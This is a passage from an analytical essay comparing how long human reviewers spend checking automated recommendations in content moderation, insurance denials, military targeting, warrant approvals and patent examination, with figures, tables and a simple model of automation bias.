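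If software alone made the first assessment, the changed results suggest that the physicians did more than agree with it, although some results may have changed because surgeons sent missing documents in the meantime. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine noted in its account of EFF's lawsuit that even the final approval rate was below the national 92 percent in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is rough, because WISeR covers only a few services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud.

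The first study of the trial's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. It compared patients' records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before and after the launch. The University of Minnesota's summary, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, reports that spinal steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by about 20 percent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

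The decline in injections shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the contractors wanted to see or the contractors fixed their early problems. The researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients missed were wasteful or necessary, since either careful review or random refusals could have reduced the number of injections.

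House Democrats have asked CMS for more data, including turnaround times, denial rates, appeals and overturned decisions. In its summary of the requests, Becker's Payer Issues does not mention how long clinicians spend on each refusal.

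## Review times reported in content moderation

Cigna's doctors signed every denial, but on Facebook and TikTok, software removes most offending material without anyone's approval, and moderators handle part of the rest. Most public figures for how long they spend on each post are quotas that moderators described to journalists or in court, and several of these accounts date from before 2023.

### Which posts reach a moderator

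The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish regular figures on how they moderate content. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of software. One limits how fast an account can post, to stop bots. Another removes copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. The third uses AI models to assess new posts, and may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator. Moderators also receive posts that users have reported. Software puts the most severe, fastest-spreading and most likely violations at the front of the queue.

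In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million posts and other items from Facebook in the EU, 81 percent of them automatically. The automated share varied greatly depending on which rule Meta was enforcing.

| Rule broken | Removals made automatically | Appeals that restored the post |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |
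| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |

Spam is often the same message posted thousands of times, while a threat can look like a joke to someone who doesn't know who is talking to whom. Moderators therefore see posts that are harder than average to judge.

Users won more than half of their appeals over nudity, where software makes most of the removal decisions, but only about one in six over threats and bullying, where people make most of them. This may be because people make fewer mistakes than software, or because a second moderator tends to agree with the first on a judgment call. It is also easier to recognise that a holiday photo was wrongly removed than that an insult was.

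Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta settled within 0.9 hours half of the appeals users made against its actions on their posts or accounts. That speed suggests software handles many of them, though Meta does not report how many. The DSA forbids platforms from deciding appeals "solely" by automated means. Article 22 of the GDPR uses the same word, which raises the same question of how much a person has to do.

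Meta has people review all user reports of illegal content except duplicates, and the median time to act on a report was 9.2 hours. That figure includes the time the report spent waiting in the queue, which may be most of it, so the review itself could have taken only seconds.

### Quotas in seconds

None of the published review times is a measured average like the one in Cigna's documents. For Facebook, NDTV's *Facebook's Leaked Content Moderation Documents Reveal Serious Problems* cites a New York Times report on moderators' workload, and DIGIT cites a former moderator, Sarah Katz. Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content* describes the rule for Facebook contractors in Nairobi. For TikTok, WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022) covers an American lawsuit, and The Bureau of Investigative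 Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) features a Colombian moderator, Álvaro. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, repeats what a Moroccan moderator, Samira, told Business Insider.

| Moderators | Date | Time per item | Volume | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | December 2018 | 8 to 10 seconds | About 1,000 posts a day | Reported target |
| Facebook, US (Katz) | Undated | At most 1 minute | About 4,000 posts a day | One worker's account of a target |
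| Meta, Nairobi | Undated | At most 50 seconds | Not given | Target, from workers' accounts |
| TikTok, US | March 2022 | At most 25 seconds | Not given | Target alleged in a lawsuit |
| TikTok, Colombia (Álvaro) | October 2022 | About 15 seconds | 900 videos a day | One worker's target |
| TikTok, Morocco (Samira) | Undated | 18 seconds, later 10 | 200 videos an hour, later 360 | One worker's target |

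The reported review times and volumes are not always consistent. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 posts take less than three hours, while an eight-hour shift would allow nearly 29 seconds for each. At a minute each, Katz's 4,000 posts would take 67 hours, so the minute must have been a maximum for difficult posts. To review all 4,000 in eight hours, she would have had to average about 7 seconds per post. Álvaro worked seven hours a day after breaks, so he had an average of 28 seconds per video. If he watched for 15 seconds, he may have spent the other 13 choosing a label and loading the next video.

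In Manila Bulletin's *The worst job in tech* (2018), several former moderators recall often having just a few seconds to decide, while a Facebook spokeswoman says that reviewers face no specific time limits. Both accounts could be true under a daily quota, which limits the average time per post but not the time spent on any one post. A moderator who spends five minutes on a hard case then has to make up the time on others.

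### What staffing and volume imply

Where a company publishes only its staffing and volume, dividing one by the other gives an upper bound on the average review time. Vice reported in 2018 that Facebook asked its moderators to review more than 10 million posts a week. NDTV put their number at just over 7,500. If all 7,500 had worked 40 hours a week without a break, they would have had

7,500 × 40 × 3,600 ÷ 10,000,000 = 108 seconds per post.

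The real average must have been lower, because people take breaks and go to training. But 108 seconds is more than ten times the reported 8 to 10 seconds. By the same numbers, each moderator reviewed about 270 posts per working day, roughly a quarter of the reported quota. Perhaps the quota applied only to teams with simple posts, or many of the 7,500 moderators were doing other work. On these figures, Facebook as a whole may have had enough staff for reviews longer than 10 seconds.

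TikTok's latest figures give a much looser bound. According to the trade site Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review, and had 3,738 moderators for the region. That leaves about 6.1 million removals with human review. At 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, the moderators would have worked about 3.9 million hours, or 38 minutes for each of those removals.

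The 38-minute bound is longer than moderators spend on a typical video because it leaves out the videos they watched and decided to keep. If they kept nine for every one they removed, the bound falls to 3.8 minutes, and if they kept 99, it falls to 23 seconds. A useful estimate would need the total number of items that people reviewed.

### Length, context and language

At normal speed, a moderator with 25 seconds can watch about 14 percent of a three-minute video. The American lawsuit alleges that TikTok moderators often watched several videos at once to meet their quotas. A moderator who skips through a video may still find nudity but can miss a single spoken threat.

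Livestreams have no fixed length, and a moderator must decide while the stream is still running. Tribune (2026) describes a moderator in Jakarta watching an ordinary stream turn into a fatal car crash within seconds. Company guidance is to step away from distressing content, but doing so lowers a moderator's output for the day, which affects their pay.

Reviewers also need time to look up rules and context. Facebook moderators had to consult a constantly changing rulebook they called "the bible", according to Input's *Facebook moderators are being held to unrealistic standards*. Meta gives some reviewers a tool that highlights slurs and explains how people use certain words, which should shorten the search for context while leaving the decision to the reviewer. Meta also acknowledges that complex decisions may need specialist advice, which takes more time.

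Some posts need a reviewer who speaks the language, while others, such as nude images, can go to any of about 4,600 reviewers worldwide. In the first half of 2025, Meta had 3,045 Spanish-speaking reviewers for EU content on Facebook and Instagram, but only three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. The one Maltese reviewer cannot staff a queue around the clock, however few posts are in it. TikTok had no dedicated moderators for Maltese or Irish, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024).

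Meta later reversed 24.7 percent of its automated decisions on Maltese posts on Facebook, the highest share for any EU language. Italian, which had 343 reviewers, came second at 23.1 percent, so a shortage of reviewers does not by itself explain high reversal rates. Irish had one of the lowest rates, 6.3 percent. But Meta can reverse a mistake only after somebody notices it, so a low rate in a language without dedicated reviewers is weak evidence that the decisions were accurate.

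### Speed against accuracy scores

Moderators also had to reach an accuracy score. For Samira, 95 percent of her labels had to match those that more senior moderators gave the same videos. At 200 videos an hour, she could get 10 wrong. When her manager raised the quota to 360, she could get 18 wrong, but had just over half as much time for each video.

The accuracy scores are based on samples. Input reports that Facebook moderators could make four or five mistakes a month, a failure rate of 2 percent, which implies that auditors checked 200 to 250 of each person's decisions a month. At the reported 1,000 posts a day, a moderator would make about 20,000 decisions a month. If both figures applied to the same people, auditors checked about one in a hundred of the decisions that counted toward the quota.

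A hurried mistake would then usually go unnoticed, but the few that auditors found could put a moderator's job or bonus at risk. In a 2019 investigation for The Verge, Newton found that Facebook moderators in Phoenix could lose their jobs after a handful of errors a week. In Colombia, Álvaro could earn a bonus of up to a quarter of his salary by meeting targets for speed, timekeeping and accuracy, but he usually earned little more than his basic pay.

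Speed and accuracy targets conflict mostly on hard posts, since a moderator can judge easy ones both quickly and accurately. Scoring moderators by how often they agree with an auditor creates another problem, because it rewards them for guessing what the auditor would say. The auditor's answer is often right, but it may be wrong when the moderator understands a dialect or a local joke better than the auditor.

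### The move to automation in 2025 and 2026

TikTok and Meta have both cut their number of moderators. TikTok's number for the EU fell from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 two years later, a drop of 41 percent. According to Social Media Today, Meta's fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between the company's March 2026 report and its next one.

TikTok's best-documented cuts are in London, where it put more than 400 trust and safety jobs at risk in 2025. In a letter to a committee of MPs that November, it wrote that AI, outside contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that the committee found no credible data in the letter to support this. TikTok replied that it publishes moderation statistics every quarter. According to The Independent, the MPs also thought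 the change "directly contradicts" the company's earlier emphasis on human moderators.

Moderators in London had been organising for union recognition when TikTok announced the restructuring. According to *TikTok sued by former workers over alleged union-busting*, they had complained of being asked to do too much with too few resources and wanted more say over their workflows. Unions and campaigners called the cuts "union-busting" in an open letter published by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. TikTok called the accusation baseless.

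Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years, giving accuracy as the main reason (Meta, 2026). In early tests, its newer AI systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also spotted hijacked accounts from a combination of changes that each looked harmless to a human reviewer. Software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, sparing people some of the worst of it. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

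The Financial Times reported that large language models had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review, and that Meta planned to exceed 90 percent for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. One insider objected that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that, according to informants, Meta intends the savings to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this.

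The models learned from moderators' past decisions. If those moderators had ten seconds per post, the training data presumably includes some of their hurried mistakes. Comparing a model's answers with similar decisions would not reveal those mistakes.

Automation should give the remaining moderators more time per post if it reduces their work faster than the company cuts staff. The number of posts can be a misleading measure of that work because some posts take longer to review than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts need 10 seconds each and the other 100 need two minutes, for a total of 21,000 seconds. If software takes over the 900 easy posts, moderators have 90 percent fewer posts but only 43 percent less work, and the average review time needed rises from 21 seconds to 120. A company that cut its moderators by 90 percent, or kept the old quota, would leave them far too little time.

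### How often the software is wrong

TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today. It removed about 112 million items in that period, 93.8 percent of them automatically, so the remaining 2.4 percent would be about 2.5 million wrong removals in six months. For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2 percent on 27.8 million removals. The drop does not prove that the software got worse, because the later total included comments for the first time, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* explains, and the earlier accuracy figure was for TikTok's "moderation systems" generally.

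Meta's overall reversal rate is also hard to interpret. Meta reversed 4.1 percent of automated decisions on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025, but the rate for Facebook posts was higher in every EU language and was 10.7 percent in English. The overall rate also covers accounts, and Facebook closed about 105 million of them automatically in the same period. Those closures probably lower the overall rate, since few people appeal to get a fake account back. Meta warns that some of the posts it restored had not been removed in error, and that some errors are never reversed.

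Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items posted worldwide in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1 percent would be 200 million, although the true number may be far lower. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describes an error rate that was steady except in the fourth quarter of 2025, when the number of false positives more than doubled.

Appeals also give some evidence of moderation errors, but as in health insurance, most people never appeal. The European Commission counted 165 million appealed decisions since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. Facebook received 491 decisions from these bodies in the first half of 2025, and 295 went against it. Some of those 295 may not reflect moderation errors, because one body, Appeals Centre Europe, may rule for the user by default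 if it does not receive the content within 30 days, according to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026). The dispute bodies' rulings are not binding, and Facebook put 32 percent into effect.

### The harm from waiting

Platforms have a good argument for speed, because a threat or a video of child abuse does harm for as long as it stays up, and copies may spread before a reviewer reaches it. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), a TikTok director told MPs in March that the company had found 99.3 percent of the material it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before any user reported it. He said TikTok removed 90 percent of this before anyone had seen it and 95 percent within 24 hours. Requiring a person to approve each removal first would have exposed more people to the material.

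Those percentages cover only the videos TikTok removed, not harmful videos it never found. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the following quarter, 93.4 percent of them within a day of posting. The other videos, nearly 12 million, stayed up longer.

A platform can limit a post's reach quickly and make the final decision later. While fact-checkers assess a video for misinformation, TikTok keeps it out of the "For You" feed, where users spend most of their time. It then restores the video to the feed, removes it, or leaves it up without recommending it. Software could similarly hide a suspected threat within seconds and give a moderator several minutes to read the surrounding conversation.

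Staffing such checks would be expensive but conceivable. Software removed about 153 million of the videos in that quarter. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 2.5 million hours, or about 6,500 moderators working 30 productive hours a week. At ten minutes each, it would take about 65,000 moderators. Holding posts until someone has checked them would also delay posts that break no rule. A video about today's protest may have lost most of its audience by the time a moderator releases it.

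## What a figure in seconds shows

The best-known review times from military targeting, health insurance and content moderation are all in seconds, but they come from different kinds of evidence. The Israeli officer estimated how long he usually spent, Cigna's figure is an average from company records, and the moderators mostly described targets they had to meet.

| | Targets marked by Lavender | Claims denied through PxDx | Posts on Facebook and TikTok |
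|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 20 seconds per target | 1.2 seconds per claim | From about 8 seconds to 1 minute per item |
| What it describes | One officer's usual time on his own step | The average for more than 300,000 denials in two months | Mostly quotas and maximum times |
| Who reported it | An unnamed officer, to journalists | Journalists who saw Cigna's internal records | Moderators, a lawsuit and press reports |
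| Who disputes it | The Israeli military rejects the wider account but gives no times | Cigna calls the figure inaccurate but gives no other | A Facebook spokeswoman said reviewers had no specific time limits |
| What the reviewer checked | Whether the target was male | Nothing in the patient's file, according to former employees; the codes, the coverage policy and other details on the claim, according to Cigna | Whether the item broke a rule, and which one |
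| What came before | Software marked the person | Software found that the diagnosis did not match the test | Software or a user flagged the item |
| What came after | Under the military's rules, an assessment of civilian harm and a commander's decision | A denial letter, which the patient could appeal | Removal or release, a possible audit and a possible appeal |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Not after the strike | Yes, by paying the claim, though few patients appeal | Usually, though a restored post may have lost its audience |

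Cigna's doctors were the fastest, but each of their mistakes typically cost a patient a few hundred dollars. The Israeli officer took about 17 times as long over a decision that could kill someone. Ranking the two cases by review time alone would wrongly make Cigna's look more serious.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose Cigna's doctors gave no time at all to 99 percent of the claims they denied and two minutes to each of the rest. The average would be

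0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 120 = 1.2 seconds.

Of the 300,000 denials, 3,000 would have had a short but real review and the other 297,000 would have had none. If the doctors had instead spent exactly 1.2 seconds on every claim, the average would be the same, but they would not have read any of the files. The difference would matter a great deal to a patient, especially if the doctors had picked out the 3,000 most doubtful claims to review.

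The former Cigna doctor who described signing 50 denials in ten seconds spent 0.2 seconds on each. If most denials went through at that pace, about one claim in 120 could have had two minutes without raising the average above 1.2 seconds. But Becker's reports, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, that Cigna says mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a full batch of 50 would take one minute.

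An average also depends on which cases it includes. Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. If that share held in the two months in question, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. Dividing the doctors' time by all 5 million gives 0.07 seconds per claim. That figure sounds worse but is less useful, because nobody expects a doctor to study a claim before the insurer pays it.

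A low average limits how much careful review can have taken place. The share of cases that received at least t seconds cannot be larger than the average divided by t. With an average of 1.2 seconds, at most 1 percent of the claims can have received two minutes, and at most 0.2 percent can have received ten. If the Israeli officer's 20 seconds were a true average, at most one target in 30 could have received ten minutes of his time. The rule sets no lower limit, so an average of ten minutes could come from one case that took all day and dozens that took no time.

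The argument therefore depends on whether the 1.2-second figure is right. According to ProPublica, the figure comes from spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked. After the article appeared, Cigna gave four examples of what it considered mischaracterised or missing information, none of which concerned the review time. It later called the figure inaccurate in court. Its initial failure to dispute the figure is mild evidence that the figure is right.

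### One reviewer's step and the whole chain

The Israeli officer's 20 seconds covered only his own step. Under the rules the IDF describes, other people still had to assess and approve the strike.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tries to work out how much review the rest of the chain could have provided. He starts from the Israeli air force's announcements of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. An Israeli academic had estimated that the command running the war had at most 50 lawyers. Allowing for shifts and other duties, Elliott assumes that perhaps ten were assessing targets at any one time, and finds it implausible that so few could have reviewed that many targets diligently.

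His own numbers show a less serious problem than he suggests. In an hour, ten lawyers have 600 working minutes between them, or nearly 17 minutes for each of 36 targets. That is 50 times as long as the officer's 20 seconds, though it may still be too little for a strike on a family home. A former military lawyer named Cox, replying below the essay, adds that many target files do not need a lawyer's review. Cox had taken part in thousands of these reviews and often found problems that a non-specialist would have missed.

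But the later steps can correct the officer's mistake only if somebody checks the same question again. A lawyer who weighs the military value of killing a Hamas commander against the risk to his neighbours may assume that the man is one. If so, 17 minutes of careful review would not reveal that Lavender had marked the wrong person. Elliott thinks the two accounts of the war fit together in roughly this way, with the military describing how the process was supposed to work and the officers describing how people used the tools under pressure, but he has no records from inside the process to confirm it.

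### Three reviews with misleading times

Suppose a hospital bills an insurer twice for one scan. Software flags the second bill, and a clerk sees two entries with the same patient, date, procedure and invoice number. She rejects the duplicate after two seconds. Her review is meaningful because everything she needed was on the screen and she would have acted differently if the invoice numbers had not matched. Two seconds would be too short if the patient might have had both knees scanned that day, because the clerk would have to open the notes.

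A doctor spends ten minutes reviewing a software recommendation to refuse surgery. She can see the software's summary of the scan but not the scan itself. She reads the summary twice, checks it against the coverage rules and agrees. The software had misread the scan, and she could not have noticed the error even though she spent 500 times as long as the average review at Cigna.

A commander approves a strike in 20 seconds, after three analysts have spent an hour confirming who lives in the building and where the intelligence came from. He reads their conclusion, sees that none of them objected, and signs. His 20 seconds are much less worrying than the Israeli officer's, provided that the analysts actually checked the target's identity and could have stopped the strike. If each assumed that somebody else had checked it, their hour of work adds little.

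### How long judges take without AI

To judge whether an AI recommendation caused a short review, it helps to know how long people take without one. American police, for example, usually need a judge's permission, called a warrant, to search someone's home. The officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime.

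Judges in Utah review warrant applications online, and the system records to the second when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. The time between the two excludes how long the application waited to be opened. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 reviews by nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The table gives the results in minutes and seconds. The last column also includes applications that officers withdrew.

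| | Approvals | Denials | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth took at most | 0:57 | 2:33 | 0:57 |
| Median | 2:50 | 6:54 | 3:03 |
| Three-quarters took at most | 5:13 | 11:58 | 5:54 |
| Mean | 14:23 | 108:48 | 22:45 |
| Mean without the 17 longest reviews | 6:47 | 20:51 | 9:03 |

Judges approved more than 93 percent of applications on the first attempt and 98 percent eventually. Denials took more than twice as long as approvals, but the measured time included writing down a reason for the denial, so the difference may not come from closer reading.

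Including the 17 longest reviews, about one in 2,000, more than doubles the mean. The log records the longest as lasting 126 days, though presumably the judge was not reading throughout. Their effect on the mean probably explains part of a dispute about the study. KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) reports that the state's courts put the average at about 12 minutes per warrant, and it also calls the study's three minutes an "average". Three minutes is the median, so both numbers could be right. The courts also say they pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers did not correct them. KSL NewsRadio does not report what the inaccuracies were.

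When The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing the search of a massage parlour, court officials defended quick approvals by saying that a judge may have read and rejected an earlier version, or may have just read the same facts in a related application. These are good reasons for some fast reviews, but they do not explain the overall pattern. The median approval time rose by two seconds when de Figueiredo and colleagues left out resubmitted applications, and fell slightly when they left out affidavits that closely resembled others. Leaving out requests for blood tests from suspected drunk drivers, which are short and urgent, raised the median by only 21 seconds.

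Heavy caseloads are another possible explanation, but they evidently did not determine how long a judge spent on each application. Utah's busiest district, which includes Salt Lake City, received about 15 applications a day, usually with one judge on call. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken that judge about two and a half hours, which would have been heavy but not impossible on top of arrest warrants, bail decisions and other urgent work. The slowest judges there typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest, though over time they should have received broadly similar applications.

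Judges had this habit before the online system existed. Richard Van Duizend and others watched 84 warrant proceedings for a study published in 1985 and found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. Quick review and near-universal approval can therefore arise without a software recommendation, even among trained judges whose constitutional role is to be an independent check. An institution that finds the same pattern among people who review an AI system's output cannot assume that the AI caused it. It would need to know how the same people reviewed similar cases before they used the AI.

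### What short and long times can establish

The Utah researchers also had the text of most approved applications, so they could compare the time a judge took with the time needed to read the affidavit. The median affidavit had 979 words. An average adult, who reads about 238 words of nonfiction a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Someone reading 350 words a minute would need two minutes and 48 seconds, almost exactly the median approval time. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

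That conclusion depends on how fast judges read. At 650 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for key words than to reading, a judge could get through the median affidavit in 90 seconds. Judges are practised readers of these documents, and they can reasonably skip the standard wording and the paragraph on the officer's qualifications. The median length of the facts alone was 465 words.

The extreme cases do not depend on such assumptions. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application for a night-time raid in which officers would enter without knocking. The affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, which would take more than four minutes to read even at 650 words a minute. Unless the judge already knew the text from a related application, they did not read all of it before approving the raid.

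If a file takes minutes to read, a very short logged time can show that the judge did not read it in full, because the logged time is normally an upper limit on reading time. It also includes opening the document, clicking the buttons and sometimes editing the warrant. It would not be an upper limit if the clock restarted partway through a review. Some judges reported that the software had thrown them out during a review. The researchers found no sign that this shortened the recorded times, but they acknowledge that their data might not have revealed it.

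A short review time does not show that the decision was wrong. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with thin or overly broad justifications, but nothing to contradict their expectation that most approvals were justified. A short time does not always explain a mistake, either. In one case, a judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that let police seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector", without naming its owner or a place. The affidavit contained only four sentences of facts, few enough to read in 39 seconds. The judge may have skipped them, or read them and missed that the name was not in the warrant.

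A long review time shows much less. A judge who had a file open for 20 minutes may have been reading a difficult affidavit or talking on the phone. Even 20 minutes of reading would not show that the judge understood the evidence, had all of it, or felt free to refuse. De Figueiredo and colleagues also had no standard for how long a proper review should take, so they cannot say what share of the three-minute reviews were too short.

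Remembered review times are less reliable than logged ones. Judges who heard about the Utah results were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. They did not test this, but it is a reason for caution with the Israeli officer's 20 seconds. Common Dreams quotes a source known as B., who told the same journalist that a person had to verify each target "for just a few seconds". Twenty seconds could be several times as long as that, and neither man timed his reviews. If soldiers overestimate, as judges seem to, the real time was shorter than they reported. But an officer who regretted his part in the bombing could have understated it.

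### What institutions would need to log

Most of these disputes persist because the institutions either never kept the records that would settle them or have not published those records. Four kinds of data would answer most of the questions.

- The time each reviewer spent on each case, at each step of the chain. The institution should publish the spread, including the fastest tenth and the median, because a mean can hide thousands of approvals that took no time. It should also compare reviewers with each other. Utah's statewide median gives no hint that some judges took about a minute over half of their warrants.
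- Which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long. This would largely settle whether Cigna's doctors looked at anything beyond the codes, and it would expose the ten-minute review by a doctor who never saw the scan.
- How often each reviewer overrode the recommendation, by type of case, together with the files of the cases they rejected. Utah's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications from its system 21 days after officers submit them, and the courts kept only the approved ones. The researchers could therefore time the denials but could not read what the judges had turned down.
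- How many seeded errors each reviewer caught, with the time spent on each. Seeded errors are the only item here with a known right answer. They have to be as hard to spot as real mistakes, and somebody must make sure that a planted target or a planted refusal never takes effect.

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose two reviewers both have a median review time of 20 seconds and override 2 percent of recommendations. One opens the relevant page of every file and catches 17 of 20 seeded errors. The other opens one file in ten and catches two. Only the first reviewer is providing a real check, but review time and override rate alone would not distinguish them.

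Reviewers who know their institution is timing them may leave files open to look thorough, which is another reason to rely more on seeded errors than on review times. Collecting the times should cost little for any institution whose reviewers work on a screen. The 1.2-second figure is known only because Cigna was already tracking its doctors' speed.

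## Whether more time makes reviewers catch more errors

A reviewer cannot read a file in one second, but she may not catch more mistakes in twenty minutes than in ten. Evidence from the US patent office suggests professionals let more doubtful cases through when they have fewer hours for each. Results from experiments with AI advice are less consistent. Extra time mostly helps people who know enough to recognise a wrong recommendation, and it can also lead them to reject correct ones.

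### Hurry and the machine's head start

Psychologists often describe a quick choice between two answers as an accumulation of evidence. A person takes in one detail after another, some of them misleading, and commits once the evidence favors one answer strongly enough. In this account, the speed-accuracy trade-off arises because someone in a hurry commits on weaker evidence, so a few misleading details are more likely to result in the wrong answer.

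Suppose a clinician is deciding whether a request meets the coverage criteria, and each detail in the file points to the correct answer 60 percent of the time. If she commits when one answer leads by k details, her chance of being right is

1 / (1 + (0.4 / 0.6)^k).

A machine's suggestion changes the reviewer's starting point. If she counts it as two details in favor of the suggested answer, that answer is already two details ahead when she opens the file.

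| Lead she waits for | Details read on average, no suggestion | Right, no suggestion | Right when the machine is right | Right when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 95% | 37% |
| 5 | 19 | 88% | 96% | 72% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% | 99% | 96% |

The suggestion lowers the clinician's accuracy most when she is hurried and the machine is wrong. It also raises her accuracy most when she is hurried and the machine is right, which can hide the harm. If the machine is right nine times in ten, the hurried clinician is right 89 percent of the time with its help and 77 percent without it. A manager would see a large improvement, although the machine alone would have been right 90 percent of the time. The table also shows diminishing returns from more reading. Without a suggestion, going from 19 details to 48 takes two and a half times as much reading and adds only ten points of accuracy.

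A reviewer can reasonably start out favoring the software's recommendation. By the same arithmetic, advice from software that is right 90 percent of the time should count as much as about five details, and at 99 percent it should count as much as about eleven. As the software's errors become rarer, a sensible reviewer needs more contrary evidence before she rejects a recommendation, so she misses a larger share of the errors.

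People searching images show a similar pattern. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom find anything also give up sooner, so a longer time limit may not help them much.

The accumulation model suits decisions that take seconds better than it suits a long file, where a single scan may settle the question.

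### Patent examiners who lose hours

The strongest evidence on review time comes from patent examination, without AI recommendations. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications (prior art), and judges whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that the applicant deserves the patent, so the examiner must grant it unless she can state a reason to refuse.

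The office sets an examiner's hours per application by technical field and pay grade. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15 percent. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4.

Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions. Examiners also reach each grade after different numbers of years, so the researchers could separate the effect of having less time from the effect of having more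 experience.

The table gives the changes between grade 7 and grade 14, when the time per application falls by about half, after adjusting for experience.

| Measure | Average | Change from grade 7 to grade 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 68% | up 10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of the grounds for rejection | 45% | down 4.6 points |
| Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | 55% | down 2.0 points |
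| US patents that the European and Japanese offices both allowed too | 44% | down 7.0 points |

Without the adjustment for experience, the grant rate rose by 18.6 points. The change in searching is small and was measured only in applications that became patents.

Frakes and Wasserman give good reasons to doubt that promoted examiners granted more patents because they had become lazier or had less supervision. Formal supervision loosens only at the last two promotions, but the grant rate rose at the earlier ones as well. Obviousness rejections fell most consistently, and they take the longest to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources. Grant rates also jumped at each promotion and then drifted down while examiners stayed at the same grade, whereas growing laziness would have pushed them up.

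None of these measures counts errors directly. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so their refusals are a reasonable sign of a weak patent, but those offices can be wrong too. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a grade 7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. On the legal site Jotwell, a reviewer of their work points out that this estimate assumes the effects seen around promotions apply generally, and asks whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality.

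A follow-up on drug patents removes some of the doubt about promotions. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, looked at "secondary" patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes a drug. In the year after an examiner's promotion, the share of her secondary patents that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points, from an average of about 86 percent. For patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check, the share fell by only 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

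In February 2010, the US office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. European approval of secondary patents then rose, while that of active-ingredient patents did not change. Because the extra time did not depend on promotion, this is better evidence that the hours themselves matter. The drop after promotions faded within about a year, which suggests that examiners partly adapt to having less time. The drop also seemed smaller when examiners may have had the European office's search report, so better information can apparently make up for some of the lost time.

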